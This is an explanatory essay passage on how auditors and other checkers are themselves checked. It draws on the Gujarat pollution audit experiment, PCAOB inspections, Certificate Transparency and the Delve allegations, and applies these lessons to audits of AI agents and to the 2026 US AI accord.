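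Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At that price, some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

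The experiment randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new arrangement. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The state's pollution regulator approved the changes and was part of the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

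At plants that kept the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of chimneys exceeded the limit for particulates, but the colleges' repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

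The new arrangement cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Average plant emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had a reason to care what the auditors wrote, because the regulator already punished serious violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants.

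The study's figures also give a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio used earlier to compare a designer's test with an independent one. If auditors passed every reading that really was within its limit, then under the old arrangement they also passed about 65% of the readings that were over it, for a ratio of about 1.5. Under the new arrangement they passed about 14% of those, for a ratio of about 7. For particulates alone, the old ratio was only about 1.1, lower than the 1.2 assumed earlier for a designer's own assessment, even though these auditors were outsiders.

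Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Some false reporting continued. Pollution in Gujarat is also a special case, because a second person can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the results. The study doesn't show that every auditor whom the auditee selects and pays is dishonest. A large accounting firm, for example, has more to lose from a scandal than a small, little-known laboratory. But the study is strong evidence that certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence can all fail when the auditee controls the next contract.

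The retailer's insurer could copy much of the Gujarat arrangement by picking the auditor from a panel, paying the fee out of the premium and having another firm repeat a random fifth of the tests. The insurer loses money if the audit is too lenient, which gives it a reason to choose well. But it might also favor an auditor who is too harsh, since every failure could justify a higher premium. The retailer would therefore want a way to dispute findings.

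### Ways of checking a checker

Arrangements like this are rare. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Most systems let the auditee choose and pay the auditor, and then put someone in charge of checking the auditor.

*Accreditation* happens before the auditor starts work. A body such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain examines an audit firm's staff and procedures, watches some of its audits and returns periodically. In 2025 ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for firms that certify companies' management of AI. Accreditation can exclude incompetent firms. It is less good at catching a competent firm that goes easy on a client, as Gujarat's certified auditors did, because the firm knows which audits the accreditor is watching.

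In *peer review*, another audit firm examines a sample of the auditor's finished work. American accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports normally undergo this every three years under an AICPA programme. A peer knows how audits are done and can tell a thorough test from a token one. But the reviewed firm generally picks its reviewer, and both belong to a profession that would suffer from a scandal. Deloitte gave the accounting firm Arthur Andersen a clean peer review around the start of 2002, just after Andersen's client Enron had gone bankrupt. By the end of that August, Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

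Congress responded that year by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors read the audit files of firms that audit public companies. They inspect the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. The board can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. Its inspectors found that the auditor had signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rates were 26% and 20%.

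Inspectors deliberately look for risky audits and the difficult parts of them, so these rates probably overstate the problems in the average audit. Missing evidence also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Still, the auditors left these gaps even though all of them were licensed and knew that an inspector might open the file. The fall from 46% to 39% is encouraging, though a change in which audits the inspectors chose could explain some of it.

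Auditors prepare for inspections just as companies prepare for audits. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, fined KPMG $50 million, partly because people at the firm had obtained confidential information about which audits the PCAOB would inspect and had revised the files beforehand. The PCAOB also doesn't inspect SOC 2 reports or certificates for AI agents, so its inspectors would never review the file on the retailer's refund agent.

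*Liability* lets people who relied on a bad audit recover their losses. It works best when the losses are large and the claimants can wait. Colonial Bank in the United States failed in 2009 after a fraud that its auditor, PwC, hadn't caught. In 2018 a judge ordered PwC to pay $625 million, and the firm settled for $335 million the next year. People outside the audit contract may have no claim. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for negligence over accounts the lender had relied on, because the firm might then owe money to almost anyone who read them. Many American courts have since relaxed that rule, to different degrees. If the retailer wants its insurer to trust the audit, the simplest step is to have the auditor agree in writing that the insurer may rely on the report.

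The remaining approach is to publish the underlying records so that anyone can check them. The best example comes from certificate authorities, the companies that verify websites' identities.

### Certificate authorities

A browser that connects to a bank must verify that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. It does this by checking a *certificate*, a signed file that links the website's name to a cryptographic key. Companies called *certificate authorities* issue these files after checking that the applicant controls the name. Browsers accept certificates from dozens of authorities, and in general any of them can issue one for any website, so a single careless authority puts the users of every website at risk.

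Browser makers therefore require each authority to pass regular outside audits. The authority chooses and pays its own auditor, much as plants did in Gujarat.

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the government, had passed its audits. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but didn't tell the browser makers. It had missed one that was valid for Google's websites, which someone then apparently used to spy on people at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran.

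A Gmail user in Iran, not an auditor, exposed the breach in late August by asking on a public help forum about a warning in Google's Chrome browser. Chrome could detect the problem because it had a built-in list of the keys that Google really used. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and it was bankrupt before the end of September. The security firm Fox-IT investigated and found no antivirus software on the servers it examined and no secure central logging. DigiNotar had believed its certificate systems were well protected, and its audit certificate gave outsiders the same impression.

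Browser makers also began to punish auditors. In 2016 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, concluded that the Chinese authority WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a deadline for retiring an outdated algorithm. Mozilla stopped trusting new WoSign certificates and announced that it would no longer accept audits from the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, which had audited WoSign. Mozilla wasn't the auditor's client, but it was the most important reader of the audits, and an audit that browser makers reject is useless to the authority that bought it. The retailer's insurer could put the same pressure on auditors by publishing a list of those whose reports it will not accept.

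The larger change was Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google designed after DigiNotar's collapse. Authorities submit each new certificate to public logs that anyone can read and nobody should be able to rewrite. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates without signed promises from log operators to publish them. A bank can now search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

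With a simple chain of fingerprints, like the one suggested earlier for the retailer's log, a reader would have to work through a great many entries to check one. Certificate Transparency arranges the fingerprints in a tree. The log hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint covers everything. To prove that one certificate is among n others, the log only has to supply about log₂ n fingerprints. For a billion certificates that is about 30, which a phone can check almost instantly. A log's operator could still show different versions to different people, so Chrome requires promises of inclusion from more than one log, and outsiders compare the versions they receive.

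The logs soon revealed improper certificates from a company that had passed its audits. In September 2015 Google found a certificate for its own domain that it hadn't requested. The issuer was part of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates, but Google's staff quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec's count eventually passed 2,600. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who ran a small certificate business, found further problems in the logs. After investigating them, Google decided to phase out Chrome's trust in Symantec's existing certificates, and it finished doing so in late 2018.

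Public logs don't prevent bad certificates from being issued, and they help only if somebody checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for a public service. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare's own monitoring missed them until an outsider raised the issue in September 2025. Customers of an ordinary retailer are unlikely to watch a log more closely than Cloudflare, which knows as much about certificates as almost any company in the world.

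### The allegations against Delve

Compliance reports have no public log. Companies usually show a SOC 2 report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so hardly anyone can compare a hundred reports and notice something odd.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver tried to do roughly that. The writer accused Delve, an American startup whose software helps companies collect evidence for SOC 2 and similar audits, of selling fake compliance. DeepDelver, who claimed to have worked at a former Delve client, said that Delve supplied made-up evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions before the auditors had reviewed anything, and that the audit firms then signed. The writer also pointed to near-identical wording in many clients' reports.

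Delve denied this and called the post misleading. It said that it is an automation platform and doesn't issue reports, that only independent, licensed auditors reach the final opinions, and that clients may bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. It also said that what the post called pre-filled evidence was a set of templates, and that other compliance platforms offer templates too.

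An anonymous accusation proves little, and templates could explain much of the repeated wording in the reports. The wording can't show whether the tests were done, because an auditor could copy the same paragraph either way. The auditors' working papers would be much better evidence, since they should show who ran each test, on which records, and when.

Delve's reply also leaves open a question about incentives that applies to any platform that refers clients to auditors. An audit firm that gets many of its clients through one platform has a reason to please the platform as well as the client. If the platform advertises a quick pass, a slow and sceptical auditor may get fewer referrals. A buyer who receives such a report should ask who introduced the auditor and what share of the auditor's work comes from the same source.

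### Rules for AI auditors in December 2026

The US government's main document on AI audits is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers. Each company will run internal controls on its models, including controls to keep them from hacking into systems, and an internal team will check that those controls work. The company will also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent committee of its board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

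This structure is sensible, and companies in many industries already use it. But National Law Review notes that the accord has no legal force, carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, how to test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. An AI developer could truthfully say it had kept its promise after hiring a firm that depends on it for half its income and showing the report to only three directors.

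After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire their external auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. This order is awkward because the auditors may start a month before the minimum standards exist. They might spend that month helping to write the standards, but they would then be checking the companies against rules they had helped to draft.

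Audit firms have noticed the gaps too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of their work. Her article discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the audit firm A-LIGN, acknowledges that the profession would benefit, because a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

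Both firms would probably gain from rules that require accredited auditors, since higher entry requirements tend to suit companies that already meet them. The details of their proposals therefore deserve close scrutiny, but that isn't a reason to dismiss their complaint, which readers can confirm from the accord's single page. The rules might favour accounting credentials over the ability to find faults. A costly accreditation process could also keep out the small research groups that have done much of the most useful testing of AI agents so far. Desai herself accepts that assurance professionals and technical evaluators each know things the other doesn't.

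Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would place outside evaluators inside AI developers. OpenAI supports the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports a more sceptical view from Bogen, who works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, and once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta. She argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Evidence from Gujarat supports her argument, as plants there cleaned up because accurate reports went to a regulator that could cut off their power. A paper Bogen co-wrote also warns of capture, in which an industry gains control over the people meant to supervise it.

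The states have taken other approaches. The 2025 text of California's Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. Auditors enrol with a state agency before they carry out the audits the bill covers, and members of the public can report an enrolled auditor's misconduct. A register makes it harder for a discredited auditor to start again under a new name. But enrolment is little evidence of skill, since careless auditors can also fill in the form, and only people who learn that an audit was bad will complain.

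Illinois's SB 315 focuses on publication. The audit summaries it will require could let readers compare auditors over time and notice one who never finds problems. Neither the accord nor the Illinois law covers a company like the retailer, which only uses agents. The retailer's auditor is bound by the contract and accountable to any professional body they belong to and to the report's readers.

A government laboratory could check the auditors by repeating some of their tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The obvious candidate in the United States is a small centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two anonymous former officials as saying that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.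 The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but the White House also sponsored the accord and benefits if it looks like a success, so a centre that answers to it is badly placed to announce that a signatory's audit was worthless. *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa*, the Peruvian newspaper Gestión's version of the story, reported that the administration had not yet explained how it would supervise compliance with the accord.

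### Whether every checker needs another

An old objection to independent audits is that the auditor needs checking too. If the retailer's claims need an auditor because the retailer has an interest in them, then the auditor's claims need an inspector for the same reason, the inspector needs a supervisor, and so on. Either this chain never ends, and nobody has been given a reason to trust anything, or it ends with someone people simply have to trust. On this view, they might as well trust the retailer and save the money.

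Cost is the weakest part of the objection. Each layer can check a sample of the layer below. Suppose there are 1,000 audits, inspectors repeat a fifth of them, supervisors repeat a fifth of the inspections, and this continues forever. The total is

1,000 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − 0.2) = 1,250

so an endless tower of checkers would add only a quarter to the bill, if every repeat costs as much as the original audit. In practice the tower would run out of audits to check after four or five layers.

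A sample leaves most bad audits undiscovered, but it can still make them unprofitable. Let g be what an auditor gains from a dishonest report, c the chance of getting caught and L the loss that follows. Honesty pays if

c × L > g

Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work cost an auditor in Gujarat about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it. If one audit in five gets a repeat check and the check always exposes the missing work, the penalty has to exceed 130,000 rupees, or roughly three audit fees, to make skipping the work unprofitable. Losing a licence would cost a busy auditor much more than that. However, penalties don't prevent honest mistakes, and someone has to be willing to impose them.

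Also, some checks don't depend on anyone's honesty. If the retailer's auditor reports that the gateway blocked 181 of 182 forbidden operations, anyone with the script and the test copy can rerun the test, so a sceptic doesn't have to trust the auditor or anyone else who has repeated it. Certificate Transparency likewise lets anyone with a computer check its public logs. Sceptics still have to trust some things, such as the hash function and the test copy's resemblance to the live system, but many people with no connection to the retailer rely on that hash function and want to find any flaws in it.

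Checkers with competing interests help when only a few people can repeat a test. Google had no reason to protect Symantec, and Ayer had a business reason to find faults in the logs. The retailer's insurer, its payment service and a competing audit firm have different interests, so they are less likely to all stay silent about the same fault. This works even if none of them is trustworthy in general, as long as one has access to the evidence and would gain from reporting the fault.

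An auditor's skill can also be tested with planted faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The retailer's insurer could have a specialist plant ten faults in the test copy before the audit, such as a credential that never expires. It would send the auditor a fingerprint of the list in advance, so that the auditor could detect any later change to the list. If the auditor reported eight of the ten, the insurer would have direct but rough evidence of how many such faults the auditor misses. The planted faults could also discourage the auditor from ignoring a real one, because the auditor can't tell which faults were planted.

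How far these answers reach depends on the claim.

| Claim | Who can check it again | Where the chain can end |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway blocks unapproved refunds above $200 | Anyone with the script and a faithful test copy | In a test that gives the same result for everyone |
| Customers received the refunds that staff approved | Each customer | In the customer's own bank statement |
| No refused refund went through | Someone with the payment service's records | In a second auditor, with a penalty for a false report |
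| No email revealed too much | Several people who read the same emails | Possibly nowhere, if careful readers disagree |
| A developer's unreleased model is under control | The few people the developer lets in | With whoever decides which people those are |

A customer who never gets an approved refund will complain, just as a bank will object to a certificate it never requested, but someone who receives a refund that staff had refused will probably keep quiet. If the retailer published a log in which every customer could look up their own refund, it would therefore help a lot in finding failures of authorization completeness but hardly at all in finding failures of refusal safety.

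The chain of checkers also fails when they all miss the same kind of flaw. The flaw in Infineon's security chips went unnoticed through about 80 evaluations, and another by the same method would probably have missed it too. Adding such checkers costs little, as the arithmetic shows, but each may repeat the previous one's mistake. The next checker should use a different method where possible. For example, if the auditor worked from the gateway's rules, the second firm might start from the payment records and work backwards.

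Secrecy is harder to get around, because tests of an unreleased model, including those by the evaluators now working inside AI companies, can't be open to everyone, and the companies help choose who takes part. Rival evaluators can't check one another if the same few groups do all the work and hope to be invited back. A government could insist on sending its own people, as tax authorities do, which would at least take the choice away from the company. The public would then depend on the government's independence, and a laboratory that has no permanent director and reports informally to the president's staff gives the public little reason to trust that independence.
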